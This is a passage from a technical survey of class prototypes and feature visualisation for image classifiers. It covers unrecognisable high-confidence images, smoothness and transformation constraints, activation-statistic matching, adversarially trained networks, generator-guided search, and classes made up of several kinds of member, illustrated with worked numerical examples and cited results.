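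They also give an objective that would work, which adds $\log p(x)$, the log-density of inputs in general, to $\log p(c \mid x)$. By Bayes' rule, the sum equals $\log p(x \mid c)$ up to a constant. Its maximum is the most likely member of the class, which is $x = 1$ in the original example. A classifier does not provide $p(x)$, so it has to come from elsewhere.

Srinivas and Fleuret's argument complicates this last point. The logits $x$ and $-x$ produce the right log-odds of $2x$, and so do $-(x-1)^2/2$ and $-(x+1)^2/2$, which differ from the first pair by a shared function. Maximising class A's logit sends $x$ to infinity with the first pair and to the class mean with the second. The second pair consists of log-densities, and Srinivas and Fleuret propose reading any classifier's logits this way, as an implicit model of how likely each input is within each class. Maximising a logit then leads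 to a peak of that model. How typical the prototype is depends on how closely the implicit model resembles the real distribution, which classification accuracy does not measure.

They tested the idea on heatmaps made from the logit gradients of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100. Adding a training term that brought the implicit density closer to the data gave the gradients more structure and made them better explanations, but accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Pushing the density away from the data had the opposite effect. They conjecture that ordinary training produces some of this alignment unintentionally. If so, a recognisable prototype partly reflects what the network has learned about how its training images look. They doubt how much it reveals about the network's decisions.

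### Unrecognisable images with high confidence

With a single number, the search can only go too far along one line, but an image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the search can combine changes to all of them. If it changes each value by 0.01, too little for anyone to notice, and each change raises the logit by 0.0001, the logit rises by about 15 in total. That is enough to exceed almost any rival class's logit, even if the image shows no recognisable feature such as an outline or an eye. *Feature Visualization* reports that unconstrained searches end in fine-grained noise even with carefully tuned step sizes. The cause is not fully understood, but layers that skip or pool positions are suspected because they create checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

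Nguyen and colleagues made it widely known in 2014 that classifiers can be highly confident about unrecognisable images. In one experiment they used gradient ascent to maximise AlexNet's class probabilities. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable, but AlexNet classified them with 99.99% confidence. In other experiments they used evolutionary search, which mutates images at random and keeps those that score higher. They reached a median confidence of only 21.6% across the 1,000 ImageNet classes when they evolved individual pixels, but 88.1% when they evolved formulas that draw regular patterns.

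Their explanation matches the Gaussian example. A classifier has to divide up the input space, and because that space has so many dimensions, the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the part the class's photographs occupy. The classifier gives high confidence to an image deep inside the region, far from any boundary, whether or not the image is near a photograph.

Some of these images contain recognisable features of their class. The evolved pattern for "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the one for "starfish" combined orange with the blue of water. Deleting some copies of a repeated element often lowered the network's confidence slightly. The network was evidently responding to features that distinguish the class, even when they did not form an object. These responses partly carried over between networks. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random initial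 weights gave the same label to 64% of the evolved patterns, but both gave that label with at least 99% confidence for only 6% of the patterns.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove a version of this for networks built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function plus a constant. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually stays in one region, where each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have the same linear part, the gap between the largest logit and the others keeps growing for almost every starting direction, and the probability of that logit's class tends to 1. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence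 on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this by adding an extra class whose score is the largest far from the data.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. It is more relevant to searches that let pixel values leave that range. For valid images, the evidence has to come from experiments.

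In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the 2014 experiments on AlexNet and two later ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. They also tried a much cruder search. It starts from a black image, changes one random colour value of one random pixel, keeps the change if the class's probability rises, and repeats this 50,000 times without using gradients.

| Network | Median confidence, evolved pixel noise | Median confidence, one value at a time | Pixels changed by the one-value search |
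|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99.9% | 96.9% | 2.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.5% | 98.0% | 1.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.5% | 99.6% | 3.6% |

The middle columns give results for a limit of about 50,000 tries per class. With 8,000 tries, evolved noise reached only 25.9% on AlexNet, close to the 2014 figure, so the early difficulty with pixel noise came largely from stopping the search too soon. The medians don't show that some classes were resistant. The mean confidence for the one-value search was 75% on AlexNet and 80% on ResNet-50, but 99% on ViT-B/16, the easiest of the three to fool.

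Gupta and colleagues then retrained the networks with 12,000 of these images as an extra class. Evolved noise no longer worked on ResNet-50, where its median confidence fell to 2.6%. But the one-value search still reached medians above 97% on all three networks when given three times as many tries. This is a weak test of retraining, since they updated only the last layer.

Newer networks that produce feature vectors but no class scores show the same weakness. *SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) applied nearly the same search to two current image encoders of this kind. The search started from a white image and raised the cosine similarity between its feature vector and a target vector for one class. For DINOv3, the target was the mean feature vector of 50 photographs of the class. The finished images had 0.6% of their values changed and still looked blank apart from some coloured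 dots, but 85.8% of them were closer to the intended class mean than to any of the other 999. Their median similarity to it was 0.64, compared with 0.61 for real photographs of the class. For OpenCLIP, which compares images with text, the targets were captions such as "a photo of an Irish water spaniel", and 94.1% of the images matched their own caption best.

A prototype can lie close to its class mean without containing anything a person would recognise. It also reaches that position in a different way from a photograph. When the researchers blended one of their dotted images with a real photograph of the class, the similarity to the class mean often fell sharply before recovering near the photograph.

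Confidence cannot be used to detect such images, because the search has maximised it. Borji (2026) measured this on CIFAR-10 photographs in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*. He changed each image by at least a given distance while keeping the network's loss for the correct class low. The network stayed about 100% confident even when the change was as large as the image content. A separately trained network recognised only 48.5% of these images, and five people in a small pilot also did far worse than the first network.

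Detectors based on confidence flagged none of the optimised images. A detector based on distance in feature space flagged all of them, but when Borji also optimised the images against that detector, they went undetected with no loss of confidence. Distance from real examples is therefore a useful check on a prototype only if the search did not optimise that distance.

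## Constraints that make optimised inputs resemble real images

An unconstrained search often produces an image that the classifier labels with confidence but no person can recognise. Researchers therefore restrict the search, either by subtracting a penalty from the objective and maximising $z_c(x) - \lambda R(x)$, or by limiting which images the search can reach. The restriction adds information about real images, such as the tendency of neighbouring pixels to have similar colours, and most of that information does not come from the classifier. A stronger restriction tends to give a more recognisable prototype, but it also makes it harder to tell whether a detail reflects the classifier or the restriction. *Feature Visualization* places the methods on a spectrum from unrestricted search to picking real photographs from a dataset.

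### Penalties on size and roughness

The size penalty $\lambda\|x\|^2$, which leaves most of an image grey, does not distinguish fine noise from coarser patterns. The four-pixel rows (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) both receive a penalty of $2\lambda$, although the first changes value at every pixel and the second changes only once.

Total variation measures this difference. One common form adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

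$$R_{TV}(x) = \sum_{i,j} \left[(x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2\right]$$

The flickering row has a total variation of 3, and the row with one edge has 1. A smooth ramp from 1 to 0 in three equal steps has only 0.33, so the penalty also turns sharp edges into gradual ones. Blurring the image after every optimisation step has much the same effect. A bilateral filter does a little better because it smooths the image but mostly preserves its edges. A soft outline in a prototype is therefore not evidence that the classifier ignores sharp outlines.

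Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of these two penalties in *Dreaming to Distill*. They synthesised images from a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, used them to train a new network, the student, to reproduce the ResNet-34's outputs, and tested the student on real photographs. When trained on images made without any penalty, the student was 13.6% accurate, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. With both penalties, its accuracy rose to 30.0%, still far below the ResNet-34's 95.4%.

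### Random shifts, rotations and crops

A different approach is to require that the image keep its high logit when someone moves or turns it slightly. The search maximises the average

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[z_c(\tau(x))\right]$$

where $\tau$ is a random transformation. In practice, the program draws a new $\tau$ at every step and computes the gradient through it.

Optimising the average logit over small shifts of the image suppresses patterns that work only at one exact position. Suppose a logit is the dot product of four pixels with the weights (1, −1, 1, −1). An image with the same four values scores 4, but shifting it one pixel to the right, with the last pixel wrapping round to the front, gives −4, so its average over the two positions is 0. With the coarser weights (1, 1, −1, −1), the matching image scores 4 in place and 0 after the shift, so its average is 2.

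Small movements are enough to suppress much of the noise. *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by at most 5%, rotates it by at most 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. This assumes that the class looks the same after such changes, which is nearly always true for movements this small but questionable for larger ones. For instance, a prototype that has to score highly at every angle cannot show whether the classifier's score depends on the object being upright.

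### The Prototype Generation recipe

Tagade and Rumbelow combine a smoothness penalty with much larger transformations. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Fill a 224 × 224 colour image with random values between 0 and 1.
2. Adjust the image to lower what they call the probability variance loss, until the network gives every class roughly the same probability. No class then has a head start.
3. Normalise the image with the mean and standard deviation of the ImageNet training set.
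4. Apply a random affine transformation: scaling by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3, rotation by up to 180 degrees, and a shift of up to half the image's width and height.
5. Compute the loss $L = L_c + L_{hf}$. The first term is the negative logit, $L_c = -z_c$, and the second penalises large differences between adjacent pixels.
6. Update the pixels with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each value, at a learning rate of 0.05.
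7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for 512 steps in all.

The paper gives neither a formula nor a weight for the high-frequency term $L_{hf}$, so nobody can reproduce the recipe exactly from it. The method adjusts the pixels directly because, the paper reports, the main alternative of searching over frequencies gave images less representative of the class.

The ranges in step 4 are far wider than those in *Feature Visualization*: 180 degrees of rotation instead of 5, and shifts of up to 112 pixels instead of 24. To choose them, Tagade and Rumbelow generated goldfish prototypes from a ResNet-18 with 125 combinations of scaling, rotation and shift. They kept the combination whose prototype had activations with the highest rank correlation to the average over 100 real goldfish photographs. The five best combinations scored between 0.560 and 0.564, and their rotation limits included 30, 60 and 180 degrees.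 The measure therefore hardly distinguishes between settings that imply quite different assumptions about how a goldfish may appear.

Anyone can now run the recipe without data, but its settings were chosen using real photographs of one class. This outside information, though modest, matters later, when the same kind of similarity to real images serves as evidence that the prototypes are faithful.

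### Searching over frequencies

The Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradients of light to stripes a pixel or two wide. *Feature Visualization* searches over the coefficients $u$ of these waves instead of over pixels:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot u)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the weights $w$ are smaller for higher frequencies. In plain gradient descent, $w$ scales both the gradient that reaches $u$ and the effect of $u$ on the image. So if a broad wave has weight 1 and a fine one 0.1, equal gradients move the fine wave only a hundredth as far. The method also measures how red, green and blue vary together in the training set and changes the colour coordinates accordingly, so that a typical step alters the colours in a combination common in photographs.

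Changing the coordinates used for the search doesn't make any image unreachable or change which image has the highest logit. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the new coordinates only speed up the search or also steer it to different results. The images kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that the search had not finished. But the new coordinates still seemed to reduce fine patterns when all other constraints were turned off. A picture made after 2,560 steps, the number used in the paper, therefore depends partly on when the search stopped.

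This mild preference fails on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used a vision transformer to make ten such images for each ImageNet class and averaged their frequency content. The images had far more high-frequency energy than photographs. The researchers did not see this in older networks such as VGG.

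Their own method, MACO, makes the preference absolute. Each wave has a magnitude $r$, which is its strength, and a phase $\varphi$, which determines where its crests fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet and optimises only the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi\ \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[z_c\left(\tau\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\right)\right)\right]$$

An edge appears where the crests of many waves line up, so phases alone can produce recognisable shapes. Experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly from phase. The transformations $\tau$ are added noise and random crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average. The search runs for 256 steps.

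MACO cannot produce an excess of fine noise, but it also gives a zebra and a clear sky the same overall amount of fine detail. If every quarter of the image has to score highly, the crops may also lead the search to repeat the same feature across it. Later researchers found MACO's images repetitive.

Fel and colleagues also measured the effect of removing the crops and the noise. For one transformer, FlexiViT, the average logit rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but the images moved further from real photographs of their class in the network's intermediate layers, with the distance growing from 618 to 707 on their scale. The network thus responded less strongly to the more natural images. Fel and colleagues warn that a visualisation may need an unnatural spectrum to reveal a spurious feature, and that it would then do worse on their own scores.

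### Matching activation statistics

Fixed magnitudes control an image's pixels but not the activations it produces. Many convolutional networks contain a record of typical activations, because their batch-normalisation layers store a running mean and variance for each channel during training. The method of Yin and colleagues, DeepInversion, penalises departures from this record:

$$R_{feature}(x) = \sum_l \|\mu_l(x) - \hat\mu_l\| + \sum_l \|\sigma^2_l(x) - \hat\sigma^2_l\|$$

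Here $\hat\mu_l$ and $\hat\sigma^2_l$ are the stored values at layer $l$, and $\mu_l(x)$ and $\sigma^2_l(x)$ are the same statistics for a batch of synthesised images. DeepInversion adds this term to the cross-entropy and the penalties on size and total variation.

Adding the new term raised the CIFAR-10 student's accuracy from 30.0% to 91.4%. It also made images synthesised from an ImageNet ResNet-50 easier for other networks to classify. A ResNet-18 classified 94.4% of them correctly and a VGG-11 80.1%, compared with 28.0% and 6.7% for images made without the term.

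The statistics come with the classifier, so the method needs no photographs. However, they describe all the training images together rather than the target class. Suppose a channel is 0 everywhere on cats and 2 everywhere on trucks, and the two are equally common. The stored mean and variance are both 1. A batch with one cat and one truck matches them exactly, but a single cat image can match them only if the channel is 2 over half the picture, which means adding something truck-like. This is one reason to synthesise many images at once. In a later comparison, CLIP, which matches images with text, recognised 29.9% of DeepInversion images made in batches of 64 but only 4.7% of those made singly.

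The images show balloons among clouds and catamarans on water. Their backgrounds are very similar, with plain green for grass and plain blue for sea. Yin and colleagues suggest that the network may keep only simplified information about backgrounds, or that the similarity may come from starting every search with the same kind of noise. They also saw the style change with the optimiser's settings. Readers cannot tell from the images alone which explanation is right.

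Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, match the whole distribution of activations in each channel to that of real images from the class. They choose 50 photographs of the class at random and record their activations at several layers. In each channel, they sort each photograph's values by size and average them across photographs rank by rank. They then optimise the synthesised image so that its lowest activation in each channel approaches the lowest average, its second lowest approaches the second-lowest average, and so on.

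For example, suppose a channel has four positions and two reference photographs give the sorted values (0, 0, 1, 5) and (0, 2, 3, 5). The targets are then (0, 1, 2, 5). If the current image has the activations (4, 5, 3, 6), their targets by rank are 1, 2, 0 and 5, and the mean squared error is 7. Gradient descent lowers the first three activations much more than the last, because in the photographs this channel is strongly active at just one position. A repeated pattern would activate the channel everywhere, so the loss would be large.

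The full VITAL objective for a class consists of this loss plus small penalties on size and total variation. It does not include the logit, so the class enters only through the choice of photographs. This makes the method closer to inverting a class mean than to activation maximisation, and it yields typical images rather than the extreme ones other methods produce. A ResNet-50 gave VITAL's tiger a probability of 0.861, almost the same as the 0.863 for real tigers and lower than the 0.998 for DeepInversion's tiger. The second most likely class was "tiger cat" for both VITAL's tiger and real tigers.

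Görgün and colleagues compared four methods on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The ResNet-50 correctly classifies the real photographs in the last row.

| Method | Information about real images | Images the ResNet-50 recognised | Images CLIP recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier search | Preference for low frequencies, typical colours | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | Average magnitude of each frequency | 29.4% | 12.9% |
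| DeepInversion | Channel means and variances over all classes | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | Activations of 50 photographs of the class | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | | | 69.1% |

CLIP's recognition rate is higher for methods that use more information about real images. No method used CLIP to make the images, so its score is a reasonable measure of how recognisable they are. The score does not measure whether the images show what the ResNet-50 relies on.

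The two lowest figures in the ResNet-50 column are surprising, since both methods maximise that network's own logit. Görgün and colleagues blame irrelevant features in the images. The figures may also be low because the searches scored crops and altered copies, while the test used the whole image. Fel and colleagues had reported that six other classifiers recognised between 82% and 97% of the MACO images made from a related network, ResNetV2. These comparisons depend a lot on the settings.

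In one experiment with VITAL, Görgün and colleagues mixed photographs from other classes into the reference set. With 20 such photographs, the ResNet-50 still recognised 99.9% of the generated images, but CLIP's recognition rate fell from 66.6% to 47.3%. The reference photographs therefore affect aspects of the images that hardly influence the ResNet-50's decision.

In the other experiment, they weighted each activation by its relevance to the class score, estimated with layer-wise relevance propagation. The prototype for "agaric", a mushroom, showed only the cap and the colour of the spores with the weighting, but looked like a whole mushroom, stem included, without it. They describe this as a trade-off between a picture that people can interpret and one that is faithful to how the network classifies, and for class prototypes they preferred to show the whole object. If the relevance estimates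 are right, the classifier could do without the stem, which appears in the unweighted prototype because mushrooms have stems.

### Networks trained to resist small changes

The constraint can also be part of the classifier. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst small change to each training image:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta, y)\right]$$

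where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\delta$ for the change, which can have a length of at most $\varepsilon$. In the earlier example, an unconstrained search raised a logit by 15 by changing every pixel value by 0.01, a change with a total length of only 3.9. If $\varepsilon$ is at least that large, training includes the reverse change, which lowers the correct logit by 15 and causes a large loss. Training therefore makes the network less sensitive in such directions. To raise the logit of the finished network substantially, a search has to make changes that people can see.

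Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, trained a ResNet-50 adversarially on ImageNet and generated images by lowering the cross-entropy for a chosen class with ordinary gradient steps. The images looked like objects of the class, even without a smoothness penalty or a generator. They scored 259 on the Inception Score, which is higher when a standard classifier labels the images confidently and the images cover many classes. BigGAN, then a leading image generator, scored 233. On the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features of synthetic and real images and should be low, the ResNet-50 images did much worse, at 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues attribute the contrast to their images being essentially adversarial examples, which other classifiers also tend to label confidently.

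Their images reflect the starting image as well as the classifier. Each search began from a blurry image drawn from a normal distribution fitted to the pixels of real photographs of the class, and had to stay within a fixed distance of that image. A blue background behind a shark may therefore come from the starting image.

Some failures of this approach are a problem for image editing but can help someone probing a classifier see what it relies on. For example, one adversarially trained horse-versus-zebra classifier relied on backgrounds instead of the animals, so raising its "zebra" score did not produce a proper zebra.

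In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues extended the finding from class scores to feature vectors. The features of adversarially trained networks are approximately invertible, so images with matching features tend to look alike. The main drawback of these networks is lower accuracy. Santurkar and colleagues' ImageNet network was right 45% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary ResNet-50 that Yin and colleagues inverted.

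*MAGIC* (2022) guides image synthesis with a "quasi-robust" classifier, which is adversarially trained against smaller changes to its input images and keeps a high accuracy. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) steers an image generator with an adversarially trained classifier. Following such a classifier's gradient adds meaningful features of the class to an image, while following an ordinary classifier's gradient makes changes too small to notice. The reason is not fully settled, but *MAGIC* mentions a conjecture that adversarial training keeps gradients closer to the directions in which real images vary.

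Adversarially trained networks are an exception to the trade-off, because their prototypes can be recognisable with few added constraints. But someone studying an ordinary classifier cannot retrain it this way and treat the new prototypes as the original network's, because adversarial training changes what the network responds to.

### Searching through a generator

A generator is a network that turns a list of numbers $u$ into a realistic image $G(u)$. In 2016 Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues began to search over $u$ instead of over pixels, with both networks fixed:

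$$u^* = \arg\max_u\ z_c(G(u)), \qquad x^* = G(u^*)$$

Their generator came from a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to make images that a second cannot tell from real ones. The gradient passes from the logit back through the classifier and then through the generator. Noise disappears because the generator rarely produces it. This approach gives the most photorealistic results, according to *Feature Visualization*. It also makes the class probability a sensible objective, because the generator stands in for $p(x)$, which a classifier does not provide.

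The generator also adds what it has learned about photographs to the image. Suppose an image has three properties: the strength of a beak $b$, of a branch $r$ and of a fine texture $n$. The classifier's logit for "bird" is $b + 3n$. A pixel search that limits the image's overall magnitude produces three times as much texture as beak, and no branch. Suppose the generator's training photographs show birds only on branches, so that its images always have $r = b$, and that it never produces the texture. The search through the generator then returns a realistic picture of a bird on a branch, even though the branch doesn't affect the logit, and leaves out the texture, which affects it most.

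ProDG uses a much stronger generator, FLUX.1-schnell, which draws images from text by gradually turning noise into a picture. Borycki and colleagues keep FLUX and the classifier fixed and adjust the text embedding, the list of numbers that encodes a prompt. For each feature channel of the classifier, they seek a set of images that maximise purity, which is the channel's highest activation in the image divided by the length of the whole feature vector at that position. If the vector there is (3, 4), the second channel has a purity of 0.8.

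First, FLUX draws images from the names of the classifier's classes, and the method assigns each channel the name whose images give it the highest purity. For 15,000 iterations, the method then alternates between two updates meant to raise purity. One rotates the feature space by an orthogonal matrix $U$. The other changes the embeddings, with one penalty for moving far from the original class name and another for making all the images alike.

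The measured results support the method less than they first seem to:

- The classifier's accuracy does not change at all. A ResNet-34 on ImageNet stays at 73.3%, whereas InfoDisent, a competing method, lowers it to 64.1%. This follows from the algebra. The head multiplies its weights $W$ by $U^\top$, which cancels the rotation: $(WU^\top)(U g) = W g$. It shows that the method leaves the classifier's predictions alone, but not that the pictures are faithful.
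- Different images for the same channel have an average perceptual distance of 0.61 to 0.64, on a scale called LPIPS. Borycki and colleagues take this as evidence of variety. Without a comparison value, it could also mean that the images have little in common.
- In a user study with ImageNet photographs, participants saw two explanations of a prediction, one built from strongly activated classes and one from random classes. They picked the first 73% of the time, compared with 57% for EPIC and 59% for InfoDisent, which both take their prototypes from real images. But ProDG starts from class names, so a participant could often succeed just because FLUX draws recognisable animals.
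- When participants ranked the three methods by how well they reflected the classifier's decision, the average ranks were close: 1.85 for ProDG, 1.95 for InfoDisent and 2.20 for EPIC.

When Borycki and colleagues removed the purity term, they judged by eye that the pictures drifted away from the intended concept. This comparison is the best sign that the classifier contributes something. They also acknowledge that the generator introduces a bias, because FLUX may not be able to draw a concept that is foreign to it, and that specialised fields would need their own generator.

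### Images made from the class name alone

*Can Synthetic Images Serve as Effective and Efficient Class Prototypes?* is an extreme case, because it makes its pictures without using a classifier under study. The language model Grok 3 writes ten descriptions of each class, the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 turns them into pictures, and the average of the pictures' CLIP features serves as the class mean.

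With the largest version of CLIP, these class means correctly classified 59.7% of ImageNet photographs, 77.4% of photographs in a set of pet breeds and 56.2% of those in a set of satellite images. This suggests that the pictures resemble real members of their classes fairly well. Errors in the pictures, however, come from the models that made them, not from a classifier trained on real photographs. Given the class "Boxer" from the pet dataset, the language model may describe a muscular fighter in red gloves, and the generator then draws a person instead of a dog.

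If someone replaced one pet classifier with another, or with a network that had learned nothing, these pictures would stay exactly the same.

### Separating the classifier from the constraint

That observation suggests testing the other methods by changing only the classifier while keeping the constraint, the starting noise and the number of steps fixed. Any difference between the two prototypes must then come from the classifiers. If a network with random weights produces nearly the same picture as the trained one, the constraint is responsible for most of the picture.

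The test works less well as the constraint gets stronger. For example, a second bird classifier, with the logit $b + r$, does rely on branches. The generator from the earlier example only makes images in which beak and branch are equally strong, so the search returns the same image, a bird on a branch, for both classifiers. A pixel search would add a branch only for the second classifier, but its images might be too noisy for anyone to see the difference.

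## Classes with several kinds of member

An easily recognisable prototype may still show only part of its class. The "grocery store" photographs in ImageNet include shopfronts from the car park, rows of fruit and vegetables, and scenes with a cashier. A single picture has to mix these or leave some out. A class mean mixes them, while an optimised prototype often shows only one kind.

### One mean for two clusters

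Suppose half of a class's feature vectors lie close to (4, 0) and half close to (0, 4). The class mean is about (2, 2), which is 2.83 from either cluster, and the class has no members there. If a rival class lies at (2.5, 2.5), the mean is 0.71 from it, so an image made by inverting the mean could easily look more like the rival class than the class it is meant to represent.

The nearest-mean rule barely works here. A member at (4, 0) is 2.83 from its own mean and 2.92 from the rival's, but for a member at (4.5, 0.5) these distances are swapped, so the rule misclassifies it. Comparing directions is worse, because both means point the same way, so every input ties. A classifier can still be accurate on a class whose mean is useless as a prototype. For example, a network that chooses the class whenever either feature is above 3 would classify all these members correctly, and the rival at (2.5,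 2.5) too.

When the kinds differ in size, the mean moves towards the larger one. If kind $a$ makes up a share $\pi_a$ of the class and has the mean $c_a$, the class mean is $c = \sum_a \pi_a c_a$, and each kind's distance from it follows from

$$c_a - c = \sum_{b \neq a} \pi_b\,(c_a - c_b)$$

If 90% of a class's members are at (4, 0) and 10% are at (0, 4), the class mean is (3.6, 0.4), which is 0.57 from the common kind and 5.09 from the rare one.

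Research on dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a few synthetic images per class, has measured how this affects rare kinds. The synthetic images should train a new network nearly as well as the full set. Several methods adjust the images until their average features match the class mean, much as in feature inversion. In *FairDD*, Zhou, Fang and colleagues (2024) showed that these average features settle on the weighted mean above.

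In *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026), Moslemi, Dashtbayaz and colleagues tested this on a version of CIFAR-10 that mixes colour and greyscale images in unequal shares. They made 50 synthetic images per class, trained a network on them, and compared its accuracy on colour and greyscale test images. The table gives the largest gap in any class, in percentage points.

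| Share of the common kind | Trained on all the data | Trained on images matched to the class mean | Trained on images matched to an equal-weight mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 14.1 | 27.1 | 8.5 |
| 70% | 26.3 | 43.5 | 10.8 |
| 80% | 42.7 | 61.9 | 12.6 |
| 85% | 52.6 | 78.5 | 13.3 |

The last column shows their remedy, which weights both kinds equally, however common each is. It requires labels that identify the kinds, and it wouldn't help with a single image, because equal weights only return the target to (2, 2). Fifty images can average (2, 2) while each is in one cluster or the other.

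In another of Moslemi and colleagues' datasets, handwritten digits appear on coloured backgrounds, and each digit has one usual colour. Ten synthetic images of a digit, matched to the class mean, all had almost the same background. For at least one digit, a network trained on such images classified every test image with one background colour correctly and every test image with another colour incorrectly. They write that fewer images per class make the problem worse, but their results are mixed. In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, the gap grew from 56 to 83 points as the number of images per class rose from 10 to 100.

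These images are of little use for understanding any finished classifier, because distillation is not designed to explain one. But they show how completely a rare kind of class member can disappear from a summary based on averages.

### Which kind an optimised prototype shows

Suppose a search can adjust the two features directly, as long as the vector keeps a length of 4, and the class's logit is $\max(v_1,\ 1.5\,v_2)$. Members at (4, 0) have a logit of 4, and members at (0, 4) have a logit of 6. A search that starts where $v_1$ is more than 1.5 times $v_2$ moves to (4, 0) and stops, because any small step away lowers the logit. Every other search ends at (0, 4). If the starting directions are spread evenly between the two axes, 63% of searches end at (0, 4), the kind of member with the higher logit. Searches can miss a trojan in the same way if the class's ordinary features raise the logit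 more than the trigger does.

Optimisation can also produce a mixture. If the logit is $v_1 + v_2$, the best input of length 4 is (2.83, 2.83), with a logit of 5.66, while a real member of either kind scores only 4. So the outcome depends on whether the network treats the two kinds as alternatives or adds the evidence for them.

Both outcomes occur in real networks. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, criticise earlier methods for producing inappropriate mixes of colours, scales and object parts. They suggest that different areas of the image developed towards different kinds of member.

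### Starting from an average image of each kind

Their remedy changes little except the starting image. For a class of about 1,300 training photographs, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run every photograph through the network, a close copy of AlexNet, and record its 4,096 activations at the feature layer.
2. Reduce each vector to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. Then reduce it to two with t-SNE, which, like UMAP, tends to keep similar vectors together.
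3. Divide the resulting points into ten clusters with k-means.
4. For each cluster, average the pixels of the 15 photographs nearest its centre.
5. Maximise the class's logit from this average image, with a total variation penalty and small random shifts.

The average of the photographs is blurry, but it only has to supply rough colours and a layout. Averaging 15 photographs worked better than using 1, 50, 100 or 200. For "bell pepper", the ten pictures include a single red pepper on a white background, several red peppers together, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. For "grocery store", the method makes separate pictures of the shopfront, the cashier and the produce.

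The network labelled two of the grocery-store pictures "custard apple" and "fig", and ranked "grocery store" second. Nguyen and colleagues regard this as accurate, since many training photographs in the class show little except rows of fruit. Some kinds of member therefore lie close to another class. *Sparse Prototype Code* reports a related pattern in 70 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, where the features of DINOv3 7B vary at least as much along the mean of some rival class as along the class's own mean. Class means classify these 70 with an average accuracy of 60.1%, compared with 87.4% for the others. Distinct kinds of member would produce this pattern, but so would gradual variation towards a rival class.

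Some details of the finished pictures may come from the starting photographs, but the search can also change what was in them. When it started from a blend of two photographs from different clusters, it usually produced one kind or the other rather than a hybrid. It also changed details such as the number of ostriches, and it turned stuffed or cut-open peppers into whole ones.

When a kind disappears like this, the reason is hard to identify. The network may never have learned to connect stuffing with peppers. Whole and stuffed peppers may share so much, such as colour and shiny skin, that the starting point did too little to steer the search towards stuffed ones. Or whole peppers may be so common in training that most searches lead to them. Nguyen and colleagues list all three explanations and cannot choose between them. Covering the stuffing in real photographs and measuring how the logit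 changes would test the first more directly.

### Penalising images for being alike

Another remedy is to optimise several images at once and penalise similarity between them. *Feature Visualization* measures similarity with the Gram matrix of a layer, $G_{ij} = \sum_p a_i(p)\,a_j(p)$, where $a_i(p)$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $p$. It records which channels are active together. It then adds this term to the objective:

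$$C = -\sum_a \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{\operatorname{vec}(G_a) \cdot \operatorname{vec}(G_b)}{\|\operatorname{vec}(G_a)\|\,\|\operatorname{vec}(G_b)\|}$$

where $a$ and $b$ now run over the images and vec writes a matrix as one long list. Because $G$ sums over positions, moving the same shopfront across the frame hardly changes it, so the search gains nothing by doing that.

Optimising several varied images for a hidden unit corrected a plausible misreading of what it detected. A single optimised image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. Some of the varied images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur texture was a better description. Real images that activated the unit included a spoon with a texture and colour similar to fur.

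The weight on this term, $\lambda$, strongly affects what the images show. Suppose there are three images, the logit is $\max(v_1,\ 1.5\,v_2)$, and a third feature $v_3$ is unrelated to the class. No feature can be negative, each vector has length 4, and the penalty uses the cosine between feature vectors. With $\lambda$ below 0.5, all three images show the stronger kind. Between 0.5 and 3, two show the stronger kind and one shows the weaker. Above 3, the third image contains only $v_3$ and has a logit of zero, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the loss in the logit. *Feature Visualization* reports both unrelated details, such as stray eyes, and unnatural differences between images. For a unit that responds to balls, the images did not cleanly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls.

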